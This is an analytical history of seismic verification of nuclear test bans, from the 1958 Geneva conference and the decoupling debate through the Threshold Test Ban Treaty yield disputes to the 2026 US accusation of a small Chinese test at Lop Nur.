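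Fear of radioactive fallout led to the test-ban talks. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Washington wanted a control system before any ban, while Moscow wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts and called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty), point out that the Soviets read this to mean the meeting was a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant the meeting to establish whether a treaty was feasible.

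### Agreement from a single explosion

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The delegates had little trouble with tests in the air or the sea, which give off sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion traps its debris, so only seismic waves reach a distant observer. Only one such test had taken place, the 1.7 kt American Rainier explosion in Nevada in September 1957.

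The Rainier test showed why a nuclear explosion was easier to detect than to tell apart from an earthquake. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, at first announced that instruments had picked up the signal no more than 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had recorded many signals of similar size in the same 24 hours. Someone who knew when Rainier went off could find its signal in the recording. A monitor policing a ban would not know when to look, and about ten earthquakes a day send out waves of that size.

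To tell an explosion from an earthquake, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so some stations should record a downward movement. One clear downward movement therefore rules out an explosion. Upward movements are much weaker evidence, because there may be no station in the directions where the ground was pulled. A station can detect an event if any part of the wave stands out from the background trembling, but to show the direction it must record the first swing, which is often faint. The experts wanted clear readings from at least five stations.

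Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* explained that nobody could prove from seismic waves alone that a deep underground explosion had occurred, since the accused country could always call it an earthquake. To prove it, inspectors would have to visit the site, look for mine shafts and perhaps drill for radioactive material.

The number of control posts needed depended on the smallest test they had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Western scientists estimated that these would identify 90 percent of 20 kt explosions but only 5 percent of 1 kt explosions, and two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent at 1 kt would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 170 to 180 posts, about ten of them on ships. This system would identify about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5 kt explosion. Between 20 and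 100 a year would remain unexplained, and inspectors could visit those sites. The system would identify only a small percentage of earthquakes as strong as a 1 kt explosion.

Both sides accepted Penney's design, and their report called it "workable and effective". In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, which draws on the negotiating records and interviews, Jacobson and Stein (1966) found that the American scientists had agreed to the design without knowing how much risk their government would accept. When Penney introduced his plan, James Fisk, who led the Western delegation, suggested a report that would describe all three networks with their strengths and limits, but the Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, would consider only one. Over the next six days Fisk tried and failed to find out from Washington whether Penney's network was an acceptable risk. The scientists thus made a largely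 political choice about how big a secret test might escape notice, and they based the seismic part of that choice on one explosion.

Scoville, who took part in the conference, thought it had at least revealed something about Soviet intentions. Many in the American delegation had arrived suspecting that the Soviets planned to test in secret. But the Soviets pressed for a system that could detect 1 kt tests, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. They also accepted 15 to 20 posts on their own territory and the principle of inspection. These positions are reasonable evidence of good faith, although the small network the Soviets had first proposed would have missed most small tests.

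### New data and a long refusal

Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year once treaty talks opened on 31 October 1958, and all three countries hurried to test before that date. The American series, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions. Two of them, Logan at 5 kt and Blanca at about 20 kt, produced the most useful seismic data, which did not fit the Geneva report.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that senior officials learned on 30 December that the strongest signals had been only about 60 percent of the size scientists had expected from Rainier. The first swing was also harder to see at long range. Fisk told the meeting that detection had changed little but identification had become considerably harder. A working group of seismologists concluded that the experts' statements about 5 kt explosions were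 more accurate for 20 kt explosions.

Part of the error came from how analysts had averaged the Rainier readings. They used seven nearby stations that recorded the explosion and ignored three at similar distances that recorded nothing. The signal at those three was probably too weak to see, so leaving them out made the explosion look stronger. If the seven stations averaged magnitude 4.25 and the other three had each received a signal of 3.6, the average for all ten would be about 4.06. After Hardtack II, American scientists lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, although they did this by comparing the same stations' readings of the later explosions.

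The American delegation presented the new data in Geneva on 5 January 1959. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider them, arguing that the Americans had not used the exact instruments specified in the 1958 report. The Soviets regarded that report as settled, and the new data threatened the only agreed basis for a treaty.

The Soviets also had some reason to be suspicious of the data. At the December meeting, the Atomic Energy Commission was already using them to argue for a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would have let its underground testing continue. In January, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Eisenhower that the reversal "will appear to the Soviets as a breach of faith", according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The data were convenient for opponents of a ban, but they were real, and the officials at the December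 meeting treated them as genuine and worried about how to present them.

### A split along national lines

The Soviets gave way in November 1959 and sent their seismologists to Technical Working Group 2, a second meeting of experts that lasted until 18 December. Fisk and Fedorov again led the two main delegations. The Americans wanted to revise the 1958 estimates, but Fedorov treated the 1958 report almost as a legal text.

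The scientists argued first about instruments. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available for these waves. The Soviets replied that it distorted signals and did not meet the 1958 specification. In the second week the delegates discovered that the Russian and English versions of the specification differed, so the Americans built an instrument to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside a Benioff like those used for Hardtack II. When a small earthquake occurred within eight hours, the new instrument showed the direction of the first movement considerably less clearly than the Benioff did. The Soviet delegates still maintained that the Hardtack II data were irrelevant, which suggests that the instruments were not their real concern.

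Their objections to the American statistics were stronger. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Logan and Blanca had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko also wanted to exclude stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion. A layer deep in the earth spreads out the waves that would arrive at about those distances, so stations in this "shadow zone" record weak signals. Excluding these stations and two in California with very low readings raised Blanca's average magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1.

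The Americans insisted on using all the data. Their statistician, John Tukey, said that anyone who followed the Soviet procedure "would be looked at in a very peculiar way" by other statisticians. Riznichenko was right that the shadow zone has a systematic effect, but dropping weak readings had led analysts to overestimate the Rainier test.

Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found from the transcripts that each scientist's position matched his nationality exactly. The American delegates held different views on a test ban, yet they all defended the new data. Jacobson and Stein infer that the Soviet delegates had orders not to sign anything that made a ban look harder to police. Barth found no sign in the official records that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. The Americans had no orders to disagree, but Fisk said they had tried to be "as careful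 and as conservative as we could". Each delegation therefore chose, from the defensible readings of uncertain data, the one that suited its government.

The British delegation accepted most of the American conclusions, but not those on magnitudes and the number of comparable earthquakes. This is only a partial check on them, because the British government badly wanted a treaty and so was not neutral either.

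### Two formulas for the same explosions

The most consequential disagreement was over how to convert the size of an explosion into the strength of its signal. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which one extra unit means a signal ten times as large. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the Americans fitted the data with

M = 3.65 + log Y

The Soviets excluded the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and preferred

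M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The two formulas give the same magnitude when 3.65 + log Y = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y, so log Y is 1.65 and the yield is about 45 kt. For smaller tests the Soviet formula predicts a stronger signal, and the gap widens as the yield falls, from about 0.2 magnitude units at 10 kt to 0.55 at 1 kt and nearly 0.9 at 0.1 kt. The gap was therefore largest for the small tests that a cheater would be most likely to try.

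Suppose a network can identify every event down to magnitude 4.0. That magnitude corresponds to a yield of about 2.2 kt on the American formula (log Y = 0.35) and 0.5 kt on the Soviet formula (log Y = −0.3). With the same network, the largest test that could go unidentified is therefore more than four times as large on the American formula as on the Soviet one.

The formulas also changed the estimated number of earthquakes a monitor would have to sort through. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the weaker the signal from a 1 kt test, the more earthquakes there are of similar strength. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1 kt explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000. The Soviets put it at 7,400 and, in their final report, at 3,000.

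The formulas explain only part of that difference, assuming the common rule of thumb that earthquakes become about ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A gap of 0.55 units then multiplies the number by about 3.5, but 25,000 is more than eight times 3,000. The rest must come from other choices, such as which magnitude scale to use and how many small earthquakes to assume worldwide. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist in the American delegation, told Congress in 1960 that reliable counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand, and that the resulting uncertainty was considerably larger than the change Hardtack II had made.

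### The big hole

The American delegation also brought the theory of decoupling, which worried the Soviets more than the formulas did. After the 1958 conference, Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and a leading opponent of a ban, had asked scientists to look for ways to evade the control system. Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, came up with the theory in response.

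A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which produces much of the seismic signal. If the bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough that the rock springs back, and the signal is much weaker. Latter's group calculated in March 1959 that it could be up to 300 times weaker. Under the American formula, a 300 kt explosion decoupled in this way, with twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would look like an ordinary 1 kt explosion. That same month, a panel of American seismologists and physicists thought a tenfold reduction more likely.

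Hans Bethe, a physicist who favored a ban, presented the theory of decoupling alongside Latter at the 1959 talks. He had told the 1958 conference that decoupling could not work and now had to admit his mistake. He later said he felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Russians would cheat on a massive scale. Because the theory hurt the case for a ban, his support is good evidence that it was more than a debating tactic.

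Fedorov at first refused to discuss the theory. One Soviet scientist then argued that a cavity would have almost no effect on the signal, and another that it might strengthen it. Fedorov asked whether Latter, who had written a book with Teller against a test ban, had come to help achieve one or to prevent it. After several meetings the Soviets conceded that the calculations were valid but objected that nobody had shown the method would work in practice. The British reported small experiments with TNT that supported the theory. Larger American experiments soon supported it too, though they reduced the signal by a factor of less than 300. No country tried the method with a nuclear explosion until after the 1963 treaty.

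The Soviet objection that such cavities would be impractical to build was a good one. In 1962, American engineers planned a cavity for a 100-ton test and expected it to cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig, even though they had no need to hide the work.

### Three inspections or seven

The working group could not produce a joint conclusion, so the diplomats tried to reach an agreement without resolving the dispute. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75 and to inspect about 30 percent of unexplained events. American officials expected this to mean some twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviets accepted the threshold and joint research, provided that both sides also suspended smaller tests. The main remaining questions were the number of inspections and the length of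 that suspension. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit at which leaders might have settled these questions collapsed.

In early 1961 Washington still asked for twenty inspections and Moscow offered three. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and withdrew its offer in November. Meanwhile, better data from Project Vela, an American research program that grew out of the dispute, showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer shallow earthquakes than American analysts had assumed from records of 1932 and 1936. The annual estimate fell from 100 to about 40 for earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, and from 600 to 170 for those above magnitude 4.0. Burr and Montford report that the Soviets had been right to challenge the American figures. Some US Air Force scientists had also doubted the figures, but the work was so secret that the correction took years.

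After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement. The American negotiator Arthur Dean told a Soviet diplomat that the United States might accept 8 to 10 inspections. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told Fedorov privately that if Moscow agreed to a small number, Washington could probably reduce its own. Khrushchev seems to have concluded that three would be enough. By his own account, he persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer that number again, and in December he wrote to Kennedy proposing two or three. Kennedy replied that Dean had never mentioned fewer than eight.

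In Daley's account, the United States lowered its demand to seven annual on-site inspections in early 1963, and Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev did not move from his offer of three. Richards and Zavales report the same two numbers, seven and three, for a separate dispute about automatic recording stations on Soviet soil.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. The United States had by then dropped the magnitude threshold and expected 50 to 75 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union. Suppose there were 60, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 23 percent chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven would have a 47 percent chance. If a government is deterred when its expected loss from cheating is at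 least as large as its expected gain, three inspections would deter one that stood to lose at least 3.3 times what it could gain, and seven would deter one that stood to lose at least 1.1 times what it could gain. Real inspectors could have improved these odds by picking the most suspicious events. They could also have reached the right place and found nothing. A 1958 American study of on-site inspection had concluded that the chance of recovering radioactive debris was fairly small.

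Seismologists could supply the 60 in this calculation, but not the value of a secret test or the consequences of being caught. In July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban that did not cover underground tests, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and does not provide for inspections. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

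### Would better data have produced a full ban?

Richards and Zavales found that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody built the Geneva network. They estimate that the network would have improved on that level about tenfold.

Most of the improvement came from a method that neither delegation used in 1959. An underground explosion produces much weaker surface waves than an earthquake whose waves through the deep earth are equally strong. After one American explosion in the Aleutian Islands, seismologists measured a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, where a comparable earthquake would have given about 6.1. Using this method and checking an event's depth and location, analysts could identify essentially all events above magnitude 4.5. The direction of first motion, on which the 1958 experts had relied, proved very unreliable. The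 Americans were therefore right to doubt the 1958 system as its designers had described it, and the Soviets were right that monitoring could work, though not for the reasons they gave.

The last column of the table provides a check on the two formulas, based on later measurements. Its figures are rough because they come from applying the same tenfold rule to the modern count of about 7,500 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above.

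| Source of formula | Magnitude of a 1 kt test | Smallest test identified if the network reaches magnitude 4.0 | Earthquakes a year at least as strong as a 1 kt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| American delegation, 1959 | 3.65 | 2.2 kt | 17,000 |
| Soviet delegation, 1959 | 4.2 | 0.5 kt | 4,700 |
| Later measurements, Nevada | 3.92 | 1.3 kt | 9,000 |
| Later measurements, main Soviet site | 4.45 | 0.25 kt | 2,700 |

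For Nevada, where all the data came from, the correct answer was almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' estimates. For the main Soviet test site, which mattered most to Washington, even the Soviet formula was too pessimistic about detecting tests, because rock there transmits seismic waves more efficiently. The Soviets could not have known this from their own nuclear tests, since they did not carry out an underground one until October 1961.

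The best argument that better data would have led to a full test ban comes from the talks of spring 1960. American officials then expected 60 to 100 unexplained events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union, but by 1962 they expected only 10 to 15. Under the American rule of inspecting 30 percent of these events, the later estimate would have meant three to five inspections a year, close to the three that Moscow offered. If American officials had had that estimate in 1960, the two sides might have had little left to negotiate about the number of inspections.

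But that agreement would still have allowed small underground tests once the suspension ended, and a full ban also faced obstacles that had nothing to do with earthquakes. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that American superiority depended on continued testing. A treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, where critics could cite decoupling. In March 1963 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney still testified that decoupling could weaken a seismic signal 200-fold. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a fear that more accurate seismology would not have eased. Better data sooner would probably have narrowed the dispute over numbers and might have produced a stricter partial treaty, but a full ban by 1963 would still have been unlikely.

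Better data were also hard to get without testing. Richards and Zavales note that the greatest advances came from monitoring the underground explosions that the treaty permitted. The governments could have learned some of this from conventional explosives, but they did not trust each other's results. In March 1960 the Soviets fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported signals as strong as those of a 5 kt nuclear test in Nevada, a result modern seismologists would expect. Latter refused to accept the report because it lacked confirming details, and no joint body existed to supply them. An international Group of Scientific Experts began that kind of work only in 1976.

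## Measuring small and limited nuclear tests, 1974–2026

The 1963 treaty set no limit on the size of underground tests. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground weapons tests with yields above 150 kt. By then seismologists could easily tell an explosion of that size from an earthquake, so the argument moved from identifying tests to measuring their yield. American analysts had to judge from several thousand kilometers away whether a Soviet test had released 140 kt or 200 kt.

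The negotiators agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, and that each side would give the other the exact yields and locations of a few past tests to calibrate its estimates. But the governments would exchange those figures only when they ratified the treaty. In the meantime, both promised to respect the limit from March 1976. During the Reagan administration the treaty was still in the Senate, held up by arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts. Senators who suspected cheating would not approve the treaty, and without their approval Washington could not get the data it could have used to test that suspicion.

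### Why a Nevada formula overstated Soviet yields

American analysts used the same kind of formula that had divided the scientists in 1959. They fitted a line to the magnitudes of Nevada explosions whose yields they knew and read Soviet yields off that line. The method works only if a given yield produces the same magnitude in Nevada and at the Soviet test sites.

To distant stations, an explosion at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, appeared larger than a Nevada explosion of the same yield. The waves that reach these stations pass through the upper mantle, the layer beneath the earth's crust. Under Nevada this layer is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in the short waves that analysts use to measure magnitude. Under Semipalatinsk the rock is older and colder, and the waves lose much less energy.

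Seismologists call this difference test-site bias. Suppose it amounts to 0.35 magnitude units, and that magnitude rises by 0.75 units for each tenfold increase in yield. An analyst who ignores the bias then overestimates the yield by a factor of

10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.9

and a Soviet test of exactly 150 kt appears to be about 440 kt. An analyst who corrected for 0.2 of the 0.35 units would still put it at about 240 kt, well over the limit.

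Later measurements support both figures. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of 96 old explosions at Semipalatinsk. Three Western seismologists, Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine, used some of these yields in 1992 to fit a formula of the same form as those of 1959 for the Soviet site:

M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The usual formula for Nevada is

M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

For a 150 kt test, the Soviet-site formula gives a magnitude of 6.08 and the Nevada formula gives 5.68, a gap of 0.40. Applying the Nevada formula to a magnitude of 6.08 gives a yield of about 470 kt. Most published estimates of the bias for large tests fall between 0.3 and 0.45, so 0.35 is a fair, slightly cautious figure.

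In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The official method already allowed for part of the bias, but many seismologists outside the government thought the correction was too small. That year, Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes of Columbia University estimated Soviet yields from surface waves, which travel near the earth's surface and avoid most of the absorption in the mantle. They found that the seven largest Soviet explosions had almost identical yields, all close to 150 kt.

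A government testing right up to the limit would produce this pattern, but so would one that had secretly chosen a ceiling of 400 kt. Only someone who knew the bias could tell the two cases apart. No American instrument had yet measured a Soviet test at close range.

Random error made it easier to keep accusing the Soviet Union of testing above the 150 kt limit. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, put the uncertainty of the existing methods at about a factor of two, meaning that nearly all estimates would fall between half and twice the true yield. Suppose a country carried out twenty tests of exactly 150 kt, and 95 percent of estimates fell within that range. About ten of the twenty estimates would exceed the limit, and there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one above 300 kt. Anyone who looked only at the highest estimates would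 wrongly conclude that the country had broken the limit. The office looked at the whole distribution and concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

In 1986, according to press reports, the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 percent. The Reagan administration continued to accuse Moscow of a likely violation. The older, higher estimates suited the administration because it opposed stricter limits on testing, but the correction was also too small to clear the Soviets completely.

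### Instruments at each other's test sites

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, put the first American instruments near the main Soviet test site. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and wanted to embarrass the United States, which was still testing. By July, American seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, roughly 200 km from the Soviet site, and they soon added two more stations.

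In 1987 the partners set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to calibrate the equipment. The recordings confirmed that the region's rock carries seismic waves very efficiently, which supported the scientists who thought the bias was large. But the stations could not settle the dispute over yields. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off the instruments during each test.

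The Reagan administration preferred a method that did not depend on the mantle. Its engineers lowered a cable into a hole a few meters from the bomb. When the bomb went off, the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses measured its remaining length many times per millisecond. The speed of the shock wave through rock of known density gives the yield. The drawback is that visitors have to work beside another country's weapon, and the host has to invite them. Several seismologists objected that calibrated seismic stations would do nearly as well, and that no cable could help with a secret test.

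The two governments agreed in December 1987 to try the method together in the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada called Kearsarge, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk. The host country also took its own readings of each explosion. Both countries recorded the tests at distant seismic stations and exchanged the yields and seismic records of five earlier tests at each site.

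Published accounts put the American cable measurement of the Soviet test at about 115 kt. Sykes and Göran Ekström estimated about 113 kt using only seismic waves and a correction for the bias. Without the correction, the Nevada formula would have given about 365 kt.

In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that let each country use cables at the other's tests above 50 kt and take rock samples at those above 35 kt. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, and it came into force that December. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German foreign policy institute, attributes the sixteen-year delay to allegations of cheating and mutual distrust. It notes that each country carried out roughly 300 more underground tests in the meantime.

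The experiment gave both governments a measurement that neither could dismiss as the other's invention. It proved less about the tests Washington had complained about, because measuring one explosion does not show the size of the others. The yields behind the 1992 formula also came from the Soviets themselves. But the jointly measured test lies close to the same line as the published yields, and the Soviets could hardly have faked 96 results that agreed with a measurement from an American cable.

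### A magnitude 2.75 event

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small, which shifted the dispute to the smallest tests. Its monitoring network of more than 300 stations detects waves in the ground, sea and air, as well as radioactive particles and gases in the air. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT or more, a few percent of the Hiroshima yield, as the head of the test-ban organization told diplomats in February 2026 (Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*).

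That month the United States accused China of testing below this level. In a speech in Geneva on 6 February, the under secretary of state for arms control said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide it, and had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (reproduced in DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), Washington had never before directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the treaty.

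Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added on 17 February that the Makanchi station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nur nuclear test site at 09:18 Greenwich time. In Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New* (2026), he sees "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Mines usually fire a series of charges in quick succession, and the signal did not look like that or, in his view, like an earthquake. Six days later in Geneva he made a weaker claim, calling it a "probable explosion", according to AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

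The signal was tiny by nuclear standards. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) compares the new event with China's ten known tests between 1990 and 1996, which had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Even the weakest of those tests produced waves about 140 times as strong as the new event's.

On 6 February the test-ban organization said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion. On 17 February CTBTO (2026) added that the network had registered two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Washington had named. Both were far below the 500-ton level, so the organization could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone. The two statements are compatible, since a signal can be real and still too weak to classify. But the second sounded like a retreat, and Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*,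 found it unclear why the organization had not mentioned the events earlier. Yeaw contrasted the organization's new caution with an earlier assurance that the network could detect any test anywhere.

The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, which monitors for nuclear tests independently, found the same signal. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull rock along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move rock from side to side. Explosions typically produce this pattern, but a small earthquake can also produce it at a single station that lies in a direction where the earthquake sent out little shear energy. NORSAR had only one good recording, could not locate the source precisely, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

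Seismologists can do much better with several stations. In February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings from across central Asia and found that the event resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than past nuclear tests. The 2022 event was more than 100 times as strong as the one in 2020.

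The organization's coordinates raise another difficulty. Osugi places both events well over 100 km from the test site. The events are also about 59 km apart, although locations based on so little data could be far off. SWP suggests that the two signals came from an explosion in a cavity and the cavity's collapse 12 seconds later. That would require both signals to have come from the same spot. This explanation also does not fit easily with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, and nobody has published an analysis that shows a collapse.

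Analysts can also find weak events by searching the recordings for signals shaped like those of known events. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, Kitov (2026) used 76 past events in the region as templates to search the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020. The organization's analysts had listed only one event in the area over those days, a magnitude 3.87 tremor more than an hour after the alleged test. The template search found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work, and most were in places already known to be active.

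The study does not identify any of them as the alleged test. Its templates came from a catalog that starts in 2003, seven years after China's last acknowledged test, so none was recorded from a known Chinese nuclear explosion. A search using recordings of China's tests in the 1990s as templates would be more informative. Liang cites a 2020 report by two experts at an American weapons laboratory, who thought such templates might reveal new explosions of a few tons at old test sites.

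Satellite images have not helped much either. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that China could have tested elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Other images show years of new roads, drilling and tunnels at Lop Nur. This construction would be as useful for the experiments the treaty permits, which involve no nuclear chain reaction, as for a secret testing program. Similar work is visible at the American and Russian sites.

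China denies the accusation. Its ambassador said in Geneva on 23 February that it had "never conducted any activities in violation of the CTBT", and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (Shen (2026), in *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*). The suspicion has some basis, because President Trump had called in October 2025 for testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and the US speech in February used the accusation to explain that phrase. Two days after the ambassador's speech, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the two seismic events. The spokesperson called the accusation groundless and did not mention the events (Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026), *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*). If a mine or a construction crew had caused the signal, Beijing could probably have easily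 said so, but it may have had no record of what caused so small a tremor six years earlier.

The U.S. government may know more than it has published. Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether there was intelligence beyond the seismic readings (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a specialist on China's nuclear forces, takes the charge seriously partly because such intelligence might exist. The public evidence supports a small explosion somewhat better than an earthquake, but gives almost no indication of whether any explosion was nuclear.

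### How much a cavity can hide

Estimating the size of the alleged test takes two conversions, from magnitude to apparent yield and from apparent yield to real yield. The formulas from the 150 kt dispute give a rough idea of the uncertainty in the first conversion. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons on the Semipalatinsk formula and about 36 tons on the Nevada one, though neither was meant for explosions so small. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons, while its head of verification, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel it was perhaps tens of tons. SWP gives the State Department's figure as 10 tons.

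There is one excellent measurement of the second conversion. In 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3 kt device, Salmon, in a salt dome in Mississippi, leaving a cavity about 17 meters in radius. Two years later it set off a 380-ton device, Sterling, inside that cavity. The signal was about 70 times weaker than that of a tightly packed explosion of the same yield, so the 380-ton explosion looked like one of a little over 5 tons. This 70-fold reduction is the largest on record, though well short of the 300-fold reduction that Albert Latter's group had calculated in 1959. A test of several hundred tons could therefore in principle have produced the signal that Makanchi recorded.

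Salt is unusually good for decoupling because it is strong enough to hold a large cavity open and seals its own cracks. A 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang summarizes, estimated a decoupling factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities that achieved factors of 5 to 10. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but Liang reports that China's tests there took place in granite and other rock, so the factors for rock are the better guide.

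| Apparent yield | Real yield in a tunnel-shaped cavity (factor 5–10) | In a large cavity in hard rock (20–40) | In salt (70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tons (NORSAR, low) | 15–30 tons | 60–120 tons | 210 tons |
| 10 tons (State Department, according to SWP) | 50–100 tons | 200–400 tons | 700 tons |
| 15 tons (NORSAR, high) | 75–150 tons | 300–600 tons | 1,050 tons |

SWP argues that the range of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear test, since the chemical explosives in permitted weapons experiments are much less powerful. But that range already assumes that somebody exploded a device in a large cavity, which is the point in dispute. Without a cavity, the signal corresponds to about 10 tons, which a single charge of ordinary explosive could produce.

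Building the cavity would also have meant removing a lot of rock. Kitov estimates that hiding 1 kt takes a cavity of about 20 meters in radius. The volume needed is proportional to the yield, so 300 tons would need about 10,000 cubic meters, which means removing some 27,000 tons of granite. China digs other tunnels at Lop Nur and could have mixed the granite with their waste rock, or finished the work before the first of the two satellite images. Radioactive gas can also seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test. Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any, although a small, well-sealed test might release too little to detect.

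On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons program, set off chemical explosives together with radioactive tracers in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), the experiment was meant to improve detection of decoupled explosions, and the data will help validate models and refine detection software. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) links the experiment directly to the accusation against China.

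Better data on decoupling should narrow the range of factors in the table. But P Tunnel runs through soft volcanic rock, and analysts who apply a factor from Nevada to granite in western China would risk repeating the mistake of the 1970s. The United States also ran the experiment on its own soil, and Chinese scientists were not there to take their own readings, as Soviet scientists were at Kearsarge. Beijing can therefore disregard the results as easily as Latter disregarded the Soviet TNT explosion of 1960.

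### Inspections that cannot begin

The CTBT's negotiators expected that some signals would be too weak to classify. The treaty lets governments ask each other for clarification, provides for voluntary notice of large chemical explosions, and allows international inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event. None of these measures applies until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states listed as having nuclear technology in the 1990s.

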